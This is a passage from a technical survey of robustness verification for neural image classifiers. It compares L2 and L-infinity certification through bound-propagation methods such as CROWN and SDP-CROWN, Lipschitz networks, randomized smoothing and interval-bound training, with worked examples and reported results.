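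With n equal weights of size w and a radius of r, the margin can fall by up to r·n·w in the box and r·√n·w in the ball. For 784 weights of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, these maximum falls are 7.84 and 0.28. Both numbers are exact. The fall is larger in the box because the most harmful change is at a corner of the box. If only one weight is non-zero, the maximum fall is the same in both.

To apply this to a network with ReLUs, Weng and colleagues enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

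u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Substituting these lines layer by layer produces a linear function of the input that is never above the true margin. The dual-norm formula then gives this function's minimum over the ball. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust. Weng and colleagues prove that this works without an optimisation solver for every Lp distance from L1 to L-infinity, including L2.

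The metric also affects the lines, because the verifier uses the same formula to find l and u for each neuron. If a neuron computes 3x + 4y around a centre at zero, its input ranges from −7 to 7 over the box and from −5 to 5 over the disc. The vertical gap between the two lines is −l·u/(u − l), which is 3.5 for the box and 2.5 for the disc. A smaller range gives a more precise relaxation. But the verifier draws the lines for each neuron separately, which discards information about how the neurons change together. The final bound can therefore be loose on an L2 ball even though the formula for the input is exact.

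The formula does not account for the limits on valid pixels. Suppose the first input in the example is at its lowest valid value. The minimum over the allowed part of the disc is then 6 − 4 = 2, but the formula still gives 1. With a box, shortening that input's interval gives 2 directly, while finding the exact minimum for a ball takes a short numerical search.

### Hardness from the network and from the metric

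Complexity theory can help show how much of the difficulty comes from the metric. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, starts from the fact that L1 and L-infinity balls are semilinear sets, which means they can be described by a finite combination of linear inequalities. L2 balls are not semilinear.

Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust is in co-NP for L1 and L-infinity, so every non-robust network has a short proof of non-robustness that a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof lists the state of every ReLU and the rival class that wins, and a linear program can then be used to check that some input in the ball fits the list. For L-infinity, Wurm also proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in co-NP. For purely linear networks, the problem is in P for both metrics, so it can be solved in polynomial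 time.

The argument does not carry over directly to L2, because the inequalities are no longer all linear. Wurm writes that other metrics cross a "presumably large gap" to a harder class, the problems that ask whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution. Wurm does not prove this, and it looks too pessimistic for the robustness of a classifier in L2. Once the ReLU states and the winning rival are given, the inputs that fit them form a set with flat sides. Finding the point of this set closest to the centre of the L2 ball shows whether the set reaches into the ball. This is a convex quadratic problem with linear constraints, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve exactly. A failure of robustness therefore has a short proof in L2 as well. For a purely linear network, the dual-norm formula already settles the L2 question in polynomial time.

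Verification is also no easier with L2 than with L1 or L-infinity. Wurm shows how to convert an L1 problem into an L2 problem by adding layers in front of the network. These layers leave every input in the L1 ball unchanged and move the rest of the L2 ball into the L1 ball. The extended network is then robust on the L2 ball exactly when the original is robust on the L1 ball. A similar conversion turns an L-infinity problem into an L2 problem.

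Even for the L1 ball, which has flat sides, the minimum distance is hard to approximate. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum distance, where n is the number of neurons.

Most of the worst-case difficulty therefore seems to come from the ReLUs, and experiments support this. Tjeng and Tedrake verified two networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently, using an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for both. Verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the network with 121 undecided ReLUs per image, and 136 seconds for the one with 546. Training also mattered for Carlini and colleagues. When they trained their network on adversarial examples, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 L-infinity searches instead of 38, and 64 of 90 L1 searches instead of 6, though they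 could not explain why.

### Verifying a Euclidean ball

L2 robustness can be verified. Only tools that require linear constraints on the input cannot verify it directly, but their users have ways around this limit.

The simplest method is to enclose the L2 ball in the L-infinity ball of the same radius and certify the larger ball, but many robust networks will fail this test. In the (3, 4) example, the disc passes with a margin of 1, but the box around it has a margin of −1. At larger radii, enclosure is useless. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the box for an L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the image in which every pixel is 0.5, whatever the original image was. Two images with different labels can't both be certified, because the network would have to give this grey image both labels.

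Enclosure can fail even more badly for other sets. If an attack may change a few pixels by any amount, the smallest box around all the resulting images contains every valid image. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) instead calculate the exact minimum of a linear function over the attack's set by adding up the largest decreases that individual pixels can cause. This made an existing complete verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

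A closer approximation replaces the curved surface of the L2 ball with many flat faces. This takes an enormous number of constraints if they involve only the inputs, but far fewer with extra variables. For each pixel, the encoding adds a variable qᵢ that stands for the squared change, keeps it above 89 evenly spaced tangent lines to the square function, and requires the sum of all the qᵢ to be at most r². With each change also limited to between −r and r, the resulting set contains the L2 ball and extends less than 5% beyond its radius. An MNIST image needs about 70,000 linear constraints. They add no ReLUs, so they create no new cases, but they make each linear problem much larger. A counterexample may lie just outside the ball, so the user also has to check its L2 distance.

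The remaining two options keep the L2 ball exact, either by passing the quadratic constraint to a solver that accepts it or by using the dual-norm formula. Weng and colleagues timed both approaches on larger MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Both approaches enclose the ReLUs with lines, so neither gives a complete verifier. The table shows the average time per image on a single processor core.

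| Network | Method | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Optimisation solver | 20.8 s | 195 s | 48.1 s |
| 2 layers | Dual-norm formula | 0.16 s | 0.13 s | 0.14 s |
| 3 layers | Optimisation solver | 52.7 s | 714 s | 109 s |
| 3 layers | Dual-norm formula | 1.12 s | 0.91 s | 0.86 s |

With the optimisation solver, L2 took 9 to 14 times as long as L-infinity. With the formula, L2 was slightly faster than L-infinity, but the certified L2 radii were 12% to 16% smaller than the solver's. How much L2 slows verification therefore depends heavily on the method. The slowdown may also be smaller in exact searches like Tjeng and Tedrake's, where trying out ReLU states presumably takes most of the time whichever metric is used.

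### What current tools accept

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen write that most verifiers are designed for boxes, though they cite others for L2 and L1 balls. They note that linear bound propagation, which most incomplete verifiers use, introduces no error in representing any of these balls because all are convex.

The restriction to linear constraints still applies to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, so a Vehicle user who wants a Euclidean ball would have to supply one of the linear approximations instead.

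Other tools use L-infinity even though their mathematics also covers other norms. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input verify robustness together without revealing their data to each other. The derivation uses the dual norm for a general Lp ball, but the tool's stated task is to certify L-infinity robustness.

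## Experiments with bound-propagation verifiers on Euclidean balls

The dual-norm formula gives the exact minimum of a verifier's linear function over an L2 ball, but the final bound is still loose if that function approximates the network poorly. Popular verifiers build the function from a separate interval for each neuron. This approach suits a box, but on an L2 ball it ignores that a large change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others. In recent L2 experiments, verifiers of this kind certified almost no images on some networks, while newer methods certified most of the images on which an attack had failed.

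### How CROWN-type verifiers bound a ReLU

CROWN and its successors are a widely used family of bound-propagation verifiers. They keep the upper line that Weng and colleagues draw for each undecided ReLU, but the lower line doesn't have to be parallel to it. For a ReLU with input z, the lower line is α·z, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. One successor, α-CROWN, tunes α for each neuron to raise the final bound.

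The verifier works backwards from the margin. Suppose the margin is 2·ReLU(z₁) − 3·ReLU(z₂), with z₁ and z₂ both between −1 and 1. The verifier replaces ReLU(z₁) with its lower line, α·z₁, because the margin falls as ReLU(z₁) decreases. It replaces ReLU(z₂) with its upper line, z₂/2 + 1/2, because the margin falls as ReLU(z₂) increases. The margin is therefore at least 2α·z₁ − 1.5·z₂ − 1.5. The verifier then writes z₁ and z₂ in terms of the previous layer and repeats the procedure until it reaches the inputs.

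If z₁ and z₂ can vary independently, the true minimum of the margin is −3, and the linear bound with α = 0 has the same minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method of this type can do better. The upper line and the ReLU's graph enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph over the interval, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter.

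Neurons in a real network usually share inputs, so they can't vary independently even when the input set is a box. To measure how much this matters for L-infinity, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that layer-by-layer relaxations can give on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those of a faster existing method, and the distances at which an attack found adversarial examples were still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. Bound propagation is therefore already imprecise on boxes, and it loses more precision on L2 balls because the inputs themselves don't vary independently.

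### An example with two inputs

Chiu and colleagues illustrate this additional loss with the function f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) around the point (0, 0), with a radius of 1. Each input ranges from −1 to 1 over both the box and the disc. The verifier therefore uses the same upper line for both sets, ReLU(x) ≤ x/2 + 1/2, and obtains:

f(x₁, x₂) ≥ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1

The right-hand side is lowest over the box at the corner (1, 1), where it equals −2. The bound is exact because f is also −2 there. Over the disc, x₁ + x₂ is at most √2, so the bound is −0.707 − 1 = −1.707. But the true minimum of f over the disc is −√2, about −1.414, at the point (0.707, 0.707). If a network's margin were f + 1.5, the network would be robust on the disc but the verifier would return "unknown".

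The cause is the constant −1. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so f can be written exactly as:

f(x₁, x₂) = −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2

The verifier replaces the last term with −1, its worst value over the box. Over the disc, |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2, so a constant of −0.707 would be enough and would give the exact minimum of −1.414. An optimisation solver given the exact disc would also return −1.707 if it used the same upper lines.

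The loss grows with the number of ReLUs. With n inputs and a radius of 1, the box requires a constant of −n/2, while −√n/2 is enough for the ball. The box's constant is √n times too large in magnitude, but the final bound is off by a smaller factor because the linear part adds −√n/2 in both cases. For n = 784, the interval-based bound is −406 and the true minimum over the ball is −28, a factor of 14.5.

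### The corrected constant in SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite programming (SDP) gives much tighter bounds on L2 balls. An SDP relaxation adds variables for the squares and products of neuron values. An L2 ball limits a sum of squares, which becomes a linear constraint on these variables, so the relaxation can represent how a large change in one neuron restricts the others. But a layer of n neurons needs about n² of these variables, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of n. According to Chiu and colleagues, even the best SDP verifiers are impractical for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

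Their own method, SDP-CROWN, is a compromise. It keeps the slopes that α-CROWN calculates for a box and replaces the constant with one that only has to be valid on the ball. Suppose a layer contributes c₁·ReLU(x₁) + … + cₙ·ReLU(xₙ) to the margin, and α-CROWN has chosen the slopes g₁, …, gₙ. The ball has centre x̂ and radius ρ. The best possible constant is the minimum over the ball of:

c·ReLU(x) − g·x

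Chiu and colleagues derive their constant from an SDP relaxation, but a shorter argument leads to the same formula. Choose any positive number λ and add the term (λ/2)·(‖x − x̂‖² − ρ²) to the expression. Inside the ball this term is zero or negative, so the minimum of the new expression over all x, including points outside the ball, is a valid constant. This minimum is easy to calculate because each coordinate now appears in its own separate term. The result is:

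h = −½ · [λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/λ]

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0)

Every positive λ gives a valid constant, and the verifier searches for the best λ. SDP-CROWN therefore has only one more parameter per layer than α-CROWN. In the two-input example, each cᵢ is −1, each gᵢ is −½ and the centre is zero, so φ₁ and φ₂ are both −½. The constant is then −½·(λ + 0.5/λ), which is highest at λ = 0.707, where it equals −0.707. With this constant, SDP-CROWN's bound on the disc is exact.

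When the centre is zero, the best constant is −ρ times the L2 norm of the φᵢ, while α-CROWN's constant is −ρ times their L1 norm. The improvement is a factor of √n if all the φᵢ have the same size, but disappears if only one is nonzero. Chiu and colleagues prove that no better constant exists for the given slopes, but only for a single layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero. Real images and the deeper layers of a network will rarely meet these conditions. The evidence for other cases is experimental. SDP-CROWN's average constants were tighter than α-CROWN's on three trained networks.

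Chiu and colleagues also work through a three-layer network on which SDP-CROWN improves the bound from −2 to −1.414. This example is less persuasive because the −2 comes from using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers. If α-CROWN instead used the dual-norm formula to find the second layer's ranges over the disc, it would also get −1.414.

In deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs an L2 ball that contains all the values the layer's neurons can take. It finds one by multiplying the input radius by the L2 Lipschitz constant of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change in its input. If these factors are well above 1, the ball soon becomes too large to be useful.

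### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks, three for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, on the first 200 test images of each dataset. They used existing architectures but retrained every network to keep its Lipschitz constant close to 1. To do this, they first trained a network normally, then trained a new one to imitate its outputs while penalising weight matrices that stretch their inputs.

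The table shows verified accuracy on four of the networks. The attack limit is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which projected gradient descent finds no adversarial example. BICCOS extends α-CROWN with branch-and-bound, which splits undecided ReLUs into cases, and with extra linear constraints called cutting planes. The Lipschitz product, a much simpler check, multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the weight matrices to bound how far the margin can fall.

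| Network and L2 radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% | 38% | 29% | 32.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | 24.5% | 36% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% |

The CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network has about 65,500 neurons. Of the 145 images that survived the attack, SDP-CROWN certified 127 and α-CROWN certified 5. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN and 282 for BICCOS. The Lipschitz product certified 95 images with a single 1.2-second calculation for the whole network. This simple method can beat more elaborate verifiers because it tracks a ball from layer to layer without enclosing it in a box. The retraining also favors the method, because the penalty reduces the constants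 that the method multiplies.

A radius of 8/255 is common in L-infinity experiments but very small in L2, where it is equivalent to shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.14 of a brightness step.

SDP-CROWN does not lead on the smallest network, the MNIST MLP. BICCOS certified 38% of images and the related verifier GCP-CROWN certified 41%, but both needed about three minutes per image, while SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds. Splitting ReLUs into cases is evidently still feasible on a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons. A full SDP verifier did best, with 53% against an attack limit of 54%, but it took 0.3 hours per image, and the authors could not run it on any of the larger networks in a reasonable time.

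Another verifier run on the MLP passed the exact L2 input ball to a solver but relaxed each ReLU separately, and it certified only 9%. As in the two-input example, representing the input set exactly did not make up for relaxing the ReLUs one at a time.

### Geometric and functional loss

SDP-CROWN depends on small Lipschitz constants, which most networks do not have. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, address this with a new version called affine-image SDP-CROWN. They distinguish two ways in which bound propagation becomes imprecise:

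- Geometric loss occurs when the verifier encloses the values that a layer can reach in a larger, simpler set.
- Functional loss occurs when the verifier's linear function is not the best possible one for that enclosing set.

In the two-input example, α-CROWN has only geometric loss. It encloses the disc in a box, but its lines are exact on the box.

The original SDP-CROWN can have both. Its geometric loss arises because a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN then encloses in a ball or an untilted ellipsoid. Suppose two neurons compute 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the inputs form a disc of radius 1. The neurons' values fill a tilted ellipse that extends 1.62 from its centre in the longest direction and 0.62 in the shortest. A disc that contains this ellipse must have a radius of at least 1.62, so it is at least 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse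 in the ellipse's shortest direction. Later layers can enlarge the set further.

SDP-CROWN's functional loss comes from its slopes, which it takes from α-CROWN. Those slopes suit the box, but others may fit the smaller set better. If a line already touches the ReLU's graph at a point inside the smaller set, only a change to its slope, not its constant, can tighten it.

Affine-image SDP-CROWN therefore optimises the slopes as well as the constant. It also describes a layer's values as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix, so it keeps the tilt. This description is exact for the first layer. For later layers it adds no new geometric loss, but it carries over any loss from the layer before.

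The tilted shape makes the constant harder to calculate. An exact treatment would require a large matrix to be positive semidefinite at every step, which would be about as slow as a full SDP verifier. The verifier instead uses a simpler condition, based on the fact that no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can exceed the largest sum of absolute values in one of its rows. This condition is stricter than necessary, so the verifier loses some precision, but checking it takes only basic arithmetic. In convolutional layers, most of the matrix entries are zero because two pixels interact only if some filter window covers both of them. This makes the check fast enough to run on a graphics processor.

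### Results on ordinary networks

The five networks in the next table come from earlier verification research, and nobody retrained them for small Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz column gives the product of all the weight matrices' Lipschitz constants. B&B stands for branch-and-bound, and NOR and ADV in the network names appear to stand for normal and adversarial training.

| Network and L2 radius | Lipschitz | Attack limit | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with B&B |
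|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 1,132 | 98% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 514 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 325 | 75.5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 632 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 446 | 53% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

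The Lipschitz product did very well on the retrained networks but certified no images on these five. For the first MNIST network, its bound on the change in output is 1,132 × 0.15, or about 170, which is presumably far larger than any margin. α-CROWN certified between 0% and 5% of images.

On CNN-A-Adv, the new method with branch-and-bound certified 49% of images, while the original SDP-CROWN certified 9% without it. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the better bounds. The new method certified 39.5% without splitting any ReLUs, which is a fairer figure to compare with the original's 9%. BICCOS does use branch-and-bound, so its 13.5% is comparable with the 49%. It took 123 seconds per image and the new method took 49, both with a limit of 150 seconds.

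Chiu and colleagues used the tilted shape only in the first layer of these five networks. In a separate test, they compared several versions by their average margin bounds over 20 images. Optimising the slopes tightened the original SDP-CROWN's bounds, and adding the tilted shape tightened them further.

They also reran the nine networks with small Lipschitz constants. Without branch-and-bound, the new method certified 2 to 11.5 percentage points more images than the original. Both versions used the same balls on these networks, so the gain presumably comes from the slopes. With branch-and-bound, the new method certified 84.5% of images on the MNIST ConvSmall network, which equals the attack limit and leaves no image undecided.

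ConvSmall has the same architecture as the two MNIST networks in the table, so comparing them shows how much accuracy was lost in retraining. ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of test images correctly, while CNN-small NOR and CNN-small ADV both reach 98.5%. When only the Lipschitz product and the original SDP-CROWN were available, this loss was arguably necessary to make the network verifiable. The new method certifies 96.5% of images on CNN-small ADV at a radius of 0.25, more than the 84.5% on ConvSmall at 0.3. The radii differ slightly, but retraining a small network like this one before verifying it in L2 no longer looks necessary.

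All these results are for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels and networks with ReLUs, the only activation function that SDP-CROWN supports. The group that developed the method also produced the results, chose the networks and radii, and set up the competing verifiers. A better-tuned competitor would be unlikely to reverse the ranking when differences are as large as 39.5% versus 9%, but the exact gaps are less reliable.

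### Comparisons on the same network

Both papers describe bound propagation as effective for L-infinity and surprisingly weak for L2, but their experiments test only the claim about L2. The 2026 paper derives a version of its bound for L-infinity and other Lp balls, but every reported result in both papers is for an L2 ball.

Older measurements by Weng and colleagues on two small MNIST networks include both metrics, and the proved radii were closer to the true minimum distance for L2. The proved L-infinity radii averaged 41% and 37% of the exact minimum distance. The proved L2 radii were 77% and 58% of the distance that an attack found. The true minimum cannot be larger than that distance, so the L2 radii were at least 77% and 58% of the true minimum.

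These results are compatible with the failures on larger networks. The dual-norm formula gives exact ranges for the first-layer neurons, whatever the number of inputs. The verifier loses precision afterwards, when it treats the neurons as independent, and this loss can grow with the square root of the number of neurons in a layer. It is therefore small in small networks. If this explanation is right, bound propagation on L2 balls gets worse as networks get wider, but is not weak in general.

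Treating neurons as independent also causes problems on boxes. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 test cases that are robust by construction, mostly for L-infinity balls. In one family of networks, the neurons come in pairs that compute w·x + b₁ and −w·x + b₂, with the constants chosen so that at least one neuron in each pair is always active. A verifier that treats each neuron separately cannot rule out that both are inactive. Splitting the ReLUs into active and inactive cases can recover this information. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch-and-bound, certified 13 of the 14 networks in this family within the ten-minute limit for each.

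Troxell and colleagues found a bug that made one popular verifier certify networks that were not robust, and its developers have since fixed it. The study did not test SDP-CROWN, but it shows why independent tests of verifiers are useful.

A fair comparison of the two metrics would need comparable radii. One could choose, for each metric, the radius at which the same attack succeeds on half of the images, and then compare how many of the remaining images each verifier certifies. The networks' training should not favour either metric, which rules out networks retrained for small L2 Lipschitz constants. The experiment should also vary layer width, because the theory predicts that α-CROWN's disadvantage on L2 balls grows with width.

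## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from added noise

The verifiers described so far analyse a finished network one image at a time. Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing instead get the certified radius from a formula. A Lipschitz network's architecture limits how fast its scores can change. Randomized smoothing counts a network's answers on many noisy copies of the input. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that both techniques are most effective for L2. Researchers had to develop other methods for L-infinity.

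### From a margin to a radius

A network has Lipschitz constant L in some metric if moving the input by a distance r never moves the list of scores by more than L·r. Suppose the network's highest score exceeds the second-highest by m.

In L-infinity, every score can change by up to L·r. In the worst case, the top score falls by L·r while the runner-up rises by L·r, so the margin m falls by 2L·r. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of m/(2L).

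In L2, the squares of all the score changes add up to at most (L·r)². The margin m can therefore fall by at most √2·L·r, which happens when the top score drops by L·r/√2 and the runner-up rises by the same amount. This gives a certified radius of m/(√2·L).

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give one formula for both cases. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one run of the network. They also show why the margin means little without L. On one CIFAR-10 image, a standard network has a margin of 10.2, which disappears within an L2 distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, although by the formula its margin is only 0.34.

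### Layer constants in the two metrics

The usual way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers. A ReLU has constant 1 in both metrics, so the weight matrices determine the result:

- In L2, a matrix's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch the length of any change.
- In L-infinity, it is the largest absolute row sum. Each row holds one neuron's weights, and by the dual-norm formula a box of radius r can change that neuron by r times the sum of their absolute values.

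For the two neurons from the previous section, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, the absolute row sums are 1 and 2, so the L-infinity constant is 2. The L2 constant is 1.62.

Row sums are easier to compute than the largest singular value, which takes an iterative calculation. Brau and colleagues warn that the common power method approaches this value from below. A program that stops too early underestimates L and reports too large a radius. Other methods avoid this by approaching the value from above. Certifiers can also have ordinary bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues in which a flawed certifier reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that radius.

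The product of L-infinity constants is easy to compute but not much use, because interval bounds are never worse and take little more computation than running the network. Interval arithmetic also multiplies each interval's half-width by the absolute weights, as the formula in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) shows, but it keeps a separate sum for every neuron, while the product applies the largest sum to all of them. The product can be more useful in L2, as the previous section's results on retrained networks showed.

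### Orthogonal layers

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can still be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, and such overestimates multiply in a deep network.

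L2 networks can avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. For any change d:

‖Wd‖² = dᵀWᵀWd = dᵀd = ‖d‖²

An orthogonal layer therefore preserves the L2 length of every change. A hundred such layers in a row still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound is exact for them. A layer that shrinks some changes would also keep the bound at 1, but it can bring the scores closer together, which reduces the margin and the certified radius.

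Orthogonal layers preserve Euclidean distance but can increase L-infinity distance. A rotation by 45 degrees has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so its L-infinity constant, the largest absolute row sum, is 1.41. Eight of these rotations make a full turn and leave every input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 16. With n coordinates, the constant of an orthogonal matrix can be as large as √n. Only square matrices that reorder the coordinates and flip signs preserve the L-infinity length of every change. They cannot combine two pixels into one value, so a useful network can't rely on them alone.

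The activation function matters too, because a ReLU discards negative values. Many L2 networks instead sort values within small groups, which only reorders them, or take the absolute value of some.

Training also has to keep the matrices orthogonal. A penalty on non-orthogonal weights makes them only approximately orthogonal. Most methods pass unrestricted parameters through a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead uses an optimiser that moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. It approximates each step to save time, so once per pass through the training data it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This is efficient enough to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

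Image networks normally combine neighbouring pixels with small filters. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a filter on a single channel preserves L2 length only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image or invert it. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

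Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any base network, including a transformer. It makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and runs the network on each copy. The most frequent answer is the output of the smoothed classifier.

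Let p be the probability that the base network gives the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier is robust within an L2 radius of:

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean.

To derive the radius, suppose an attacker moves the input in some direction. The noisy copies move with it, and the base network may classify some of them differently. Among base networks that give the winning class the same share p of the votes, that share falls fastest when the network has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the winning class on the near side and a rival on the far side. Noise in any single direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so this boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input. The winning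 class's share falls to one half only when the input reaches the boundary, so this distance is the radius.

Brau and colleagues express the same fact as a Lipschitz bound. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(p) as a function of the input has L2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ. From this they obtain the radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. Their version also uses the runner-up's probability, which can make the radius slightly larger.

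Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the effect of a perturbation depends on its Euclidean length, not on how it is divided among the pixels. The certificate is therefore stated in L2 distance.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the L2 radius is about 1.16. On CIFAR-10, dividing by √3,072 converts this to an L-infinity radius of about 5.4/255. With ImageNet's 150,528 input values per image, the L-infinity radius is 0.76/255, less than one brightness step. Increasing σ would raise the radius if p stayed the same, but p usually falls because noisier images are harder to classify.

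The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The base network may still have an adversarial example extremely close to the certified image, so the guarantee holds only when the deployed system uses the voting procedure.

The guarantee also comes with a stated confidence, because p is estimated from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. Raising that limit to 4σ would take about 218,000 copies.

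Hu and colleagues object that an error rate of 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses and that reducing it takes many more copies. The second objection seems overstated, because when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies reduces the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius. The baseline computation is a more serious drawback. Hu and colleagues put it at thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, so most experiments certify at most 1,000 images.

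### Limits of smoothing in L-infinity

The converted L-infinity radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, is the largest that can be certified using only Gaussian noise and the value of p. Suppose the base network has the flat boundary from the derivation, perpendicular to the direction in which all n pixels brighten equally. Changing every pixel by this amount then moves the input exactly to the boundary. Since this network is consistent with the observed votes, no larger radius would be safe.

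Other noise distributions don't remove the problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, summarise three results from 2020. According to these, smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy at L-infinity radii beyond the order of 1/√n. The three proofs rest on different assumptions:

- Yang and colleagues assume that the certificate uses only how often the base network gives each answer under noise.
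- Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every base network. For a fixed L-infinity radius, the noise in almost every pixel must then grow in proportion to √n.
- Kumar and colleagues assume that the noise in each pixel is independent and has the same distribution, and they cover a broad class of such distributions.

These results leave out a constant factor, so they do not give an exact maximum for a particular dataset. With Gaussian noise, the maximum L2 radius that can be certified from 10,000 noisy copies of an image is 3.2σ. Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of 12.2, so σ would have to be at least 3.8, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Such noise would hide almost everything in the image.

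The requirement is milder on small images. For a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.14 can be enough, which helps explain why converted certificates did well there. A proof that considers only votes doesn't limit methods that use more information, such as the gradient-based one described earlier.

### Training with interval bounds

For L-infinity, the most common alternative is to train an ordinary ReLU network so that a verifier can certify it. The training program runs interval arithmetic on the box around each training image. It then calculates the usual training loss from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other class's score. Reducing this loss moves the network towards weights for which even crude interval bounds prove robustness.

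De Palma reports that the loosest bounds have worked best in training, because the resulting loss is smoother and easier to optimise. The drawback is lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, a network trained only on interval bounds classifies 67.5% of unaltered images correctly and has a verified accuracy of 56.0%.

Newer methods combine the interval loss with a loss on adversarial examples. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a "teacher" network on adversarial examples, then train a second network to match the teacher's predictions, even on adversarial inputs, while also reducing the interval loss. Their method, AD-CERT, raises the two figures to 79.2% and 65.1%. The interval loss needs only a small weight. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the weight at first improved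 both accuracy and verified accuracy, but below a certain point few of the networks' predictions could still be certified.

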